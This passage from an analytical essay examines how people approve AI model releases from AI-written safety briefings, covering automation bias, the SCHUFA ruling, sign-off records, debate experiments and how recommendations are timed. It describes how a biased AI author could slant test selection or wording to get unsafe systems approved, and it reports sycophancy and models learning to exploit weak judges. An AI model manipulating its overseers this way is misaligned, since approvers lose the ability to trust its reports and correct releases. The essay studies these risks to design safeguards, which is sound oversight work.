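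A company could still adopt Article 14 voluntarily, but it shouldn't expect much from awareness alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. In an older experiment, described in *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, experimenters told students monitoring a simulated flight that their automated aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the two conflicted, the students still followed the aid in 3.92 of 6 cases on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

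The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They were doing several tasks at once, so an approver who can focus on one briefing might do better, but a warning at the top of the briefing is still unlikely to be enough.

(A stricter rule in Article 14 would be more useful to copy. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.)

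### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has gone further and ruled that a probability can itself be a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

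The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, this article prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA's score was clearly automated. The Court held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. To show that the score had a significant effect, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

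The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions, including the duty to give the applicant meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank generally doesn't have that information, so the applicant would get no explanation of the score that had effectively settled the matter.

The ruling treats a score as a decision only where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied heavily on the German court's description of lending practice. A bank that regularly lent to people with low scores after looking at their circumstances would be a different case.

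The ruling also does not apply to model releases. Article 22 protects individuals from automated decisions based on their personal data, and a release is a decision about a product, even if it later affects millions of people. Article 22 might apply if the company used the same AI to decide whether to fire the engineer who reported the two failures.

The Court's reasoning is still relevant to a company that bans recommendations. Suppose an AI estimates a 7% chance of serious harm, company policy sets the limit at 5%, and approvers almost never question the estimate. The AI has in practice made the decision, even though the briefing contains only a finding. As in the SCHUFA case, the company also has trouble explaining the decision, because the approver who signs the halt can't say where the 7% came from.

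### What an approver can be blamed for

Whether it is fair to blame an approver depends largely on what they knew and could have found out. Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which is plausibly negligence, people rely on an automated aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they have seen that evidence and follow the aid anyway. This is deference, which means treating the system's judgement as more authoritative than one's own.

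Evidence counts as accessible here only if a person with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction with a reasonable effort. That condition moves some of the blame away from the approver:

| What happened in the invented case | What the approver did wrong | Who else may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The logs of the failures were one click away, and the approver never opened them | Negligence | Anyone who discouraged checking |
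| The approver read the logs, thought the risk too high, and signed because the AI is usually right | Deference without a good reason | Anyone who penalised overrides |
| The contrary evidence was on page 212, and the approver had forty minutes | Little, unless they could have asked for more time | Whoever set the deadline |
| The AI left the evidence out, and nothing suggested a gap | Nothing | Whoever answers for the AI's text |

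Studies have found that people with computer advice may check less information or give up their own judgment for the computer's. In a study of simulated prescribing with 120 final-year medical students, wrong computer advice increased the number of wrong prescriptions, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the error. In another study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, they gave up their own assessment for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

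Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who defer in this way can't properly justify what they did. In a high-stakes decision, they need reasons about the case itself, such as "The failures came from a faulty test, and the rerun was clean." The AI's general reliability doesn't count as such a reason, because the company put a person in charge so that someone would treat the AI's output as open to challenge.

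Deference can be rational, since someone who always follows an accurate AI may make fewer mistakes than someone who sometimes overrides it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes reasonable, especially when a system reliably outperforms people at tasks they can't verify. But they would still blame a loan officer who follows the credit score of an applicant with an irregular income, despite knowing that the system has seen few such applicants.

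The objection is weaker for frontier models because companies approve so few of them. But if a company does build up a good record of its AI's accuracy, it will be harder to blame approvers for trusting the AI, and harder to explain why the company still needs them.

Overrides should be judged by the same test. An approver who halts a release because two failures remain unexplained has a good reason that concerns the model, even if the model later proves harmless. But halting a release over one frightening transcript, without asking how the testers produced it, is as careless as signing without reading.

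### What the sign-off record needs

A signature next to "approved" can't distinguish between any of these cases. The record has to show what the approver knew and thought at the time, and the approver has to write it before anyone knows how the release turned out. For the invented case, it might look like this:

> I, M. Keller, chief executive, decided at 14:10 on 6 March to release the model to 500 customers under monitoring and not to release it generally. The AI recommended general release. I put the chance of serious harm from general release at 7% before I saw that recommendation and 6% after, and the company limit is 5%. I spent two hours reading version 3 of the briefing and the logs of both failed tests, but I did not read the logs of the 46 passes. The strongest evidence against my decision is that the failures could recur among the 500 customers. I put the chance of serious harm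 from this limited release at 2%, because staff can withdraw the model within an hour. I asked for a rerun of the failed tests with longer sessions but did not receive it. J. Marsh of the evaluation team answers for the briefing.

The list of what Keller read makes negligence easier to detect, and the entry on contrary evidence makes deference easier to detect, since Keller must either address the problem or leave a visible gap. The two estimates show how far the recommendation moved Keller's view of the risk. The last request protects Keller from becoming a crumple zone, because it shows that someone else failed to supply a test that could have changed the decision.

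Approvers should fill in the same form whether or not they agree with the AI, and write the reasons themselves. If the AI that wrote the briefing also drafts the approver's reasons for accepting its recommendation, the record will look thorough but contain no evidence of human judgement.

Even an accurate form can't ensure that the approver is able to make a real decision. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), a guide from the EU's data protection supervisor, advises organisations to give people enough time for review and to ensure that human oversight doesn't become "fall back responsibility" when a system fails. A company that allows forty minutes to review 300 pages should also record that limit and the name of the person who set it.

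### Who answers for the AI's text

The approver is poorly placed to answer for the briefing's accuracy, because a briefing is written for someone who hasn't seen all the evidence. The AI can't answer for it in any useful sense either. This leaves the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which files it could read. As in the SCHUFA case, they hold the information needed to explain the output, so they should have the duty to explain it.

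One named employee should sign for each briefing. That person needs access to the full evidence and the AI's instructions, and shouldn't belong to the team that wants the release. They can't guarantee that the AI weighed everything correctly, so they should confirm only that each number matches its source, that the briefing mentions every failed test, and that a colleague compared a random sample of passages with the underlying documents.

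Marsh could easily become a crumple zone too. If the company hands over the text at 16:45 and expects a signature by 17:00, it has only moved the problem to someone lower in the hierarchy. Marsh needs enough time for those checks and the authority to hold back a briefing that fails them.

The company should still answer to customers and regulators for a harmful release, however it divides the work internally. An approver who influences the briefing's text also shares responsibility for it. For example, an executive who tells the AI's operators to "keep it positive" is partly responsible for what the AI leaves out and can't later claim that the briefing misled them. The file should therefore include the AI's full instructions and the name of everyone who changed them.

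## When the AI author is mistaken or has an interest in the outcome

In the invented case, Marsh would check that the numbers in the briefing match their sources and that no failed test is missing. The briefing could pass those checks and still lead to a bad release, because the AI may have misunderstood a log or may favour approval. A company might forbid the AI to recommend anything in order to limit the damage, but how much this helps depends on whether the problem is a misunderstanding or a preference for approval.

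### Three faults in an author

The simplest fault is an honest mistake. The AI may misread a table, or read everything correctly but give too much weight to the 46 passes. A ban on recommendations removes most of the weighting mistakes, but a misreading would remain in the findings and could mislead the approver, as wrong aircraft data misled the pilots flying through ice. A second AI can often catch such a mistake. If two AIs each miss a flaw 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 1% of the time.

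An AI author may also share a blind spot with the system under review, because both come from similar models. Suppose the new model tends to report unfinished work as finished, and several of its 46 passes depend on such reports. An AI built on the same model may accept those reports without checking them. The briefing then lists those passes as valid, and the approver has no reason to doubt them, whether or not the briefing recommends a decision. A second copy of the same AI is a weak safeguard. If each copy misses the flaw 10% of the time, and the second misses it in 80% of the cases where the first does, both miss it 8% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

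*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that copies of one model make poor checks on each other. Panels of AI judges read a debate about a factual claim, gave a verdict and then discussed it. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right (16.5%) than when they were wrong (8.6%). In the mixed panels, they gave in less often when they were right (11.1%) than when they were wrong (27.8%).

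However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared blind spots, because the researchers instructed some judges to hold false beliefs and gave the judges in mixed panels different personalities as well as different models. An AI may also judge models from its own family too favorably. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest. They speculated that models prefer text from their own family, but did not test this.

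The third fault is a bias towards the answer the developer wants. It can come from the launch team's instructions or from sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Training can make this worse. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained to persuade a weaker AI judge got better results in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An AI trained on executives' ratings of its briefings could likewise learn to exploit the executives' weaknesses.

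Nobody seems to have measured how biased AI-written safety briefings are, but a company could adapt the method in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025). The researchers recorded the models' own opinions, described a judge to them, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice, and asked which side they would rather argue. A company could give its AI the same evidence twice, describing the approver as eager to launch one time and cautious the other. The findings should be the same both times.

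### A biased author and an approver who knows it

An approver who knows about the lean can't fully correct for it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this is true even of a perfectly rational reader. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. By choosing the best investigation for this purpose, the prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chose to investigate.

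The same calculation works for approvals. Suppose a company has 300 systems, of which 180 (60%) are safe, and the approver releases a system only when at least 90% sure it is safe. Without a briefing, the approver is 60% sure of each system and halts them all. With full evidence, the approver releases the 180 safe systems and no others.

Now suppose the author wants as many approvals as possible. It writes "proceed" for all 180 safe systems and for a share x of the 120 unsafe ones. The approver will follow as long as:

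180 / (180 + 120x) ≥ 0.9

The largest x that satisfies this is one sixth, or 20 unsafe systems. The approver therefore releases 200 systems, 66.7% of the total, and one in ten of those is unsafe.

The trick works because the approver only needs to be 90% sure that a system is safe, and full evidence would make them 100% sure about each safe one. The author can therefore mix in unsafe systems until the approver is only 90% sure about each system. The approver knows that 20 of the 200 are unsafe, but can't tell which.

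An approver who requires 90% certainty considers a harmful release nine times as bad as a safe release is good. Counting a safe release as +1 and an unsafe one as −9 gives the value of each briefing to the approver:

| Briefing | Systems released | Unsafe systems among them | Value to the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full evidence | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Biased author | 200 | 20 | 0 |

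The author's bias makes the briefing worthless to the approver, who would do equally well by halting every system. Yet the author is right about 280 of the 300 systems, and every system it says to halt is unsafe. An auditor who examined only those systems would find no mistakes, so auditors looking for this kind of bias have to concentrate on the approvals.

If a share s of systems is safe and the approver requires a probability of at least t that a system is safe, the author can get up to s/t of them approved, provided s is smaller than t. When 60% of systems are safe, raising t to 99% leaves little room for manipulation, since the author can get only 60.6% approved. The author has more room when a larger share is safe. If 85% of systems were safe and the approver still required 90%, the author could get 94.4% approved, including 63% of the unsafe ones. If more than 90% were safe, the approver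 would release everything without a briefing, and an author who wanted approvals would do best to reveal nothing.

### The same result without a verdict

Deleting the word "proceed" doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the author can choose between a thorough set of tests and a lenient one. Every unsafe system fails the thorough set, while every safe system and one in six unsafe systems pass the lenient set. The author chooses the lenient set and writes "The system passed all 48 tests", with no recommendation and no slanted wording. The approver works out that a system with this result has a 90% chance of being safe and releases it. The approver again releases 200 systems, 20 of them unsafe.

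An author who can't choose the tests can do something similar by choosing which results to take from a 300-page safety case. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an author can replace any such pattern of evidence with just a recommended action and get the same result. Evidence can also replace a recommendation, because in their model a recommendation matters only for what the reader learns from it about the system. If an author writes "proceed" for exactly those systems that passed all 48 tests, the reader learns the same thing from "proceed" as from "passed all 48 tests".

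Besides informing the approver, an explicit "proceed" may make them more tolerant of risk, as the Kentucky bail decisions suggest it can. Suppose it lowers the certainty of safety the approver requires from 90% to 80%. The author can then get 225 systems approved, 45 of them unsafe. Banning recommendations would bring the number of unsafe releases back down to 20, but the approver would still be no better off than without a briefing.

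### What the calculation assumes

The model assumes that the author settles on a policy in advance and reports truthfully under it. A human adviser may be tempted to bend the policy for a favourite project. An AI with fixed training and instructions comes closer to meeting this assumption, although its output can vary from one run to the next. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the results are the same if the author can conceal evidence, as long as the reader knows which investigation took place and can verify what the author reports.

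The assumption that the approver knows the author's policy is less realistic. A company may not know how often its AI describes an unsafe system as safe. If the approver wrongly believes that the AI is impartial, and the AI writes "proceed" for half of the unsafe systems, the approver releases 240 systems, a quarter of them unsafe. The 66.7% figure is therefore a limit on what a biased author can achieve with a well-informed, rational approver, and a trusting approver can do much worse.

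To persuade the approver, the author also has to know how sure the approver needs to be. In a working paper that extends the prosecutor's example, Robertson finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates how much the judge dislikes losses. Likewise, an AI that aims to make the approver 90% sure will get nothing approved by someone who needs to be 95% sure. This is a reason to keep the approver's risk threshold out of the AI's instructions, even if the company has agreed on it in writing. The drawback is that a person then has to compare the AI's findings with the threshold.

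Publishing the test plan in advance isn't enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite clinical trial registration as a setting that fits their model of persuasion, because the sponsor still designs the trial. At an AI company, the useful safeguard is to have someone other than the author or the launch team choose the tests and decide which results every briefing must include.

### Who really decides

Following the advice of an author with this much influence can be sensible, though it may seem careless. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options may pick something worse. Such a boss "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal, which gives the subordinate real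 authority without formal authority.

In their model, the boss learns enough to decide alone with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The boss's best option is worth B, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction α of that to the boss. Leaving aside the cost of the boss's own research, the boss can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose an approver has time to understand 20% of decisions properly, the AI understands 90% of them, B is 100 and α is 0.7. The approver can expect 70.4 by following the AI whenever they don't understand a decision, and only 20 by refusing to follow it. The AI has real authority over 72% of the decisions, even though the approver signs all of them.

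Doubling the approver's own understanding from 20% to 40% raises the expected value by 7.4, to 77.8. If the AI's interests were closer to the approver's, with α at 0.95, the same extra work would add only 2.9. So the more trustworthy the AI seems, the less reason a busy approver has to read the evidence, and an approver who hasn't read it will struggle to notice if a later version of the AI is worse.

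In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from information, so an approver who depends on one author for all the facts has little of it. Banning recommendations doesn't change this. Their distinction between hard information, which the other side can verify, and soft information, which amounts to a suggestion, is more useful than such a ban. A link to the log of a failed test is hard information, while the statement "the failures appear isolated" is soft.

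Company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to rubber-stamp a document if they only get involved once it arrives. Likewise, an approver who talks to the testers two weeks before the briefing is in a much stronger position than one who starts with the briefing.

In their model, human subordinates put more effort into finding good projects if the boss rarely overrules them, so a boss may gain by delegating decisions. This benefit mostly disappears with an AI author, because a company can have an AI read every log whether or not anyone follows its advice.

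The comparison with approvals is limited because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's proposal benefits the boss on average. An approver who can always halt a release should follow a "proceed" recommendation only if at least 90% of the systems that receive it are safe, or whatever share the approver's own threshold requires. The biased author in the earlier calculation keeps the safe share exactly at that minimum.

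### One adviser or two opponents

A biased author has influence because it controls which evidence the reader sees. An obvious remedy is to give a second AI the same evidence and have it argue the opposite side. Researchers call this "debate" and usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and single AI advisers on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The AIs could quote from the story, and a tool marked the quotes that matched the text. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The most common reason for errors with a single adviser was that judges failed to get the key quotes from an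 adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to supply those quotes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a similar finding from an earlier study, that many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and picking the most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when a single AI advised them, but more accurate when AIs debated each other. A company that relies on one AI for its briefings and rewards it for being convincing could therefore make worse approval decisions.

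Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, using only AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge couldn't see the source text, and giving the judge the text worked better than debate. An approver's equivalent of the source text is the test logs, so a debate about the logs is probably a poor substitute for reading them when there is time.

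In both experiments, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it an unusually bad adviser. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges found a single adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When it had an opponent, they caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. On the questions about hidden texts, judges were more accurate overall with the single adviser.

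### Later tests with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Participants judged the claims before and after hearing either a debate between two AIs or advice from one. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. In the 140 sessions where a person was right at first and a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% were still right at the end. Debate had a clear advantage over the single adviser for people with mainstream views on the disease. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

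Carro and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technical subjects. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but barely changed with a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Some of the debate group's gain may just be a return to the average, because the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups ended about nine points apart, which could easily be chance with roughly a hundred people in each.

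Their results also suggest how a committee of approvers might use a debate. When the researchers combined several people's separate verdicts, giving more weight to the more confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Committee members could therefore write down their verdicts before they meet.

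AI judges were a less reliable replacement for people. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging result for two-sided argument. The experiment is closer to a real briefing because its 192 participants knew that the AI was right most of the time. Each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with about seven minutes per question to talk to the AI. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This half was 73% accurate, against 69% for the other half, which was not a significant improvement. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly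 better by accepting everything it said. Those who read both arguments also had less accurate confidence in their answers, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329.

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI did much better than either the AI or the people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the AI lacked, so they could answer some questions themselves and defer to the AI on the rest. That advantage shrinks as AI models gain knowledge, though an approver may still know about customers or contracts that aren't in the AI's files.

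| Experiment with human judges | How often the single AI was wrong | Accuracy with one AI | Accuracy with arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Half the time | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Half the time | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Half the time | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Recchia and colleagues | A quarter of the time | 69% | 73% |

The benefit was smallest where the AI was most often right, which fits the pattern in the experiments on evaluative AI. Four experiments with different tasks can't establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense, because if the AI's first answer is nearly always correct, a well-argued case for the other answer is nearly always misleading.

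Even so, an approver could reasonably want to read arguments for both sides. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Kenton and colleagues' judges also caught more errors when the AI had an opponent. If the AI's worst errors are wrong "proceed" recommendations, and a harmful release is nine times as bad as a needless halt, catching one such error may be worth several needless halts.

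### What a second AI can't supply

A debate can bring up a problem only if at least one debater has noticed it. In the main debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, two copies of one model argued against each other, so both would have missed anything in the model's blind spots. A company that wants a debate to expose shared errors should use models from different developers, or have a person with access to the evidence argue one side.

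The opponent may also argue less persuasively when it disagrees with its assigned side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports this effect. An AI inclined to favour release might therefore argue poorly for halting, and the approver could wrongly conclude that the case for halting is weak. Rerunning the debate with the two AIs' roles swapped would help reveal this.

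Most of these debate experiments used questions with one factually correct answer. "Should we release the model?" has no such answer, because it depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. A debate about a factual question, such as whether the two failures have the same cause, leaves the choice of risk threshold to the approver.

Debate may also become less reliable as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four games that tested how well weaker systems could oversee stronger ones. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as that gap widened.

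A different approach is to trust neither AI's arguments and accept a claim only after it passes specific checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a protocol of this kind, in which each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. An approver can apply the idea by checking a random sample of test logs. If the AI has misdescribed 10 of the 48 logs, an approver who opens five at random has a 29% chance of missing them all. With ten logs, the chance falls to 7%. These figures hold for a biased author as well as an honest one, as long as the approver can recognise a wrong description and picks the logs after the AI has finished writing, without asking it which ones are worth reading.

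## When and in what form a recommendation can appear

An approver can check a random sample of logs to see whether the AI described the tests correctly, but the company still has to decide when the approver should see the AI's recommendation and whether the AI should make one every time. The company can withhold the recommendation until the approver has formed a view, limit it to certain cases, or attach conditions to it. The evidence on these arrangements comes mostly from medicine and online experiments, not from approvals of AI models.

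### Deciding before the recommendation appears

Under this rule, the approver reads the findings, writes down a provisional decision and only then opens the recommendation. They may still change their mind. The rule is meant to make approvers harder to mislead by having them think about the case first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they push people to think at the moment of decision.

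When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases, compared with 27% under cognitive forcing and 49% for people without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong, but it made no significant difference to accuracy across all the meals. The three forcing methods did about equally well, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer an early decision to a 30-second wait.

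*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied professionals at a task close to their daily work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, while eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its assessment with the image reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. Diagnosing first seemed to protect the radiologists slightly from the AI's mistakes, but it also led them to disregard some of its correct advice. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% for those who diagnosed first and 91% for the rest.

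The early diagnosis took no extra time. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, though individual times varied a lot. An approver might need ten or fifteen minutes to write down a provisional decision and the reasons for it, but most of that time would go to thinking they should be doing anyway.

### Clinging to the first answer

The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency to keep one's own answer in ten datasets, with tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgement only 34% of the time, and they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong.

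Emergency decisions show a similar pattern. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a correct recommendation shown after a delay led participants to fix 15 wrong answers, but they left another 51 unchanged. The delay also meant that in 31 of the 102 decisions assigned an incorrect recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared.

People are more likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are unsure of their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles and told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. When the AI contradicted their answer, their odds of adopting its answer were 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale.

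People may also revise their first answer more readily if it is a number rather than a verdict. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated a percentage, and they gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's. People can move a number partway towards the AI's, whereas someone who has written "release" can change that answer only by reversing it. This is a reason to ask approvers for a probability of serious harm as well as a provisional decision, although the experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the form of the answer matters.

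Clinging to a first decision helps an approver who rightly decided to halt and then reads a mistaken "proceed", but it is dangerous if they wrongly decided to release and then read a correct "halt". To avoid this problem, Berger and colleagues propose collecting the human and AI judgements independently and asking a second person to decide when they conflict. In their data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, and it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

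However, the method did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected the AI's mistaken answer only 47% of the time. The method also depends on the human judging the case independently, and an approver who reads findings written by the AI judges less independently, even if they haven't yet seen its recommendation.

### The strongest case for every option

In this form, the AI makes the best case it can for each of general release, limited release and a halt, without recommending one. A single AI writes all the arguments and nobody rebuts them, unlike in a debate between two opposed AI advocates. The experiments on evaluative AI gave mixed results for this kind of support, and a newer medical experiment gives a reason to doubt that a list of options helps.

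In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat difficult hypothetical cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| What physicians received | Optimal decisions | Expected result of always following the AI |
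|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice produced results significantly different from no advice. Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. They also did better than those given options to consider, but that difference could have been due to chance.

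Physicians who received a poor recommendation often chose a treatment close to it, for example with a different amount of fluid. These adjusted plans were far more often optimal than plans that differed more from the recommendation. Physicians who received several options tended to choose one from the list, whether or not the list was good. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

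This is an imperfect test of the proposal, because the AI listed treatments without arguing for them and the physicians typically spent less than two minutes on a case. But approvers can adjust a recommendation in much the same way, by changing "release" to "release to 500 customers under monitoring". A ready-made list of options may discourage them from working out their own.

Three good arguments also take about three times as long to read as one. On a single page, each gets perhaps a hundred words, and a weak option can look as good as a strong one because its paragraph is just as long. The approver should therefore name the options before the AI starts writing, and the AI should be free to say that it found no good argument for an option.

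### Reporting only whether thresholds are met

A briefing can also list the company's preset thresholds and mark each one as met or not met. The approver can read the list in a few minutes. Most of the work is in setting the thresholds, which may take days of argument before testing begins.

The veterinary experiment shows how much a mark can influence a reader. Its AI gave a confidence level for every finding and added a red triangle if the level was 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, but 48% of those between 60% and 65%, even though the AI's confidence barely differed and they could see the exact number. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the triangle raised the chance of reporting a finding by 24 percentage points for these radiologists, and by 11 points for those who made their own diagnosis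 before seeing the AI's output.

The 60% limit also came from a job other than diagnosing patients. The company was already using it for radiologists who labelled images to train AI. Similarly, a safety threshold can stay in use after its original purpose has passed, for example if a team picks a pass mark for an early prototype and nobody revisits it before release.

The typical problem with this format is that a narrow pass looks like a comfortable one. Sound models can also fail needlessly. A model with a 5% chance of missing each of 20 independent thresholds has a 64% chance of missing at least one. Approvers who see this repeatedly will get used to granting exceptions. Each line should therefore give the measured value, the limit, and who set the limit and when. The briefing also needs a space for findings that no threshold covers, or an unexplained failure could be left out.

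### Silence in borderline cases

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the AI should sometimes answer "don't know" instead of "proceed" or "halt". In their model, the approver can learn from this answer that the risk is somewhere in the middle, which the other two answers can't show. It also removes the extra blame for going against the AI, because the AI has made no recommendation.

Withholding a recommendation would help when the approver's risk estimate falls between the two shifted thresholds calculated earlier. In that calculation, an approver's threshold of 5% rose to 9.5% after "proceed" and fell to 2.6% after "halt". If this approver puts the risk below 2.6%, they release the model whatever the AI recommends, and above 9.5% they halt it. Between those values, the pressure to agree with the AI can determine the decision. If the AI gives no recommendation, the approver keeps their own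 5% threshold.

McLaughlin and Spiess also work out how often the AI should be silent in a simple example, where its evidence of danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If nobody faces extra blame, the best cut-offs are one third and two thirds, so the AI gives each of its three responses, including silence, equally often. If defying "halt" brings extra blame, both cut-offs rise and the AI recommends halting less often. In general, an AI should make a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily.

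They also prove that some policy with a "don't know" option will do at least as well as the human alone or the machine alone. This is a modest result, because an AI that is always silent leaves the human's decisions unchanged, and one that always recommends its best choice does no worse than the machine alone, provided that people override it only when their own evidence justifies it. The company still has to find out which policy suits its approvers.

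*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people making a series of personal finance decisions responded to an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes withheld it, apparently because they found it less tiring to deal with. Those who felt less expert tended to accept less of its advice.

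Senior approvers probably resemble the self-described experts, so occasional silence could make them more willing to follow the AI when it does make a recommendation. This did no harm in the experiment because all the advice was sound, but it could if the AI confidently recommends releasing a flawed model. The AI also withheld its advice at random, so the experiment can't show whether people benefit from silence in borderline cases.

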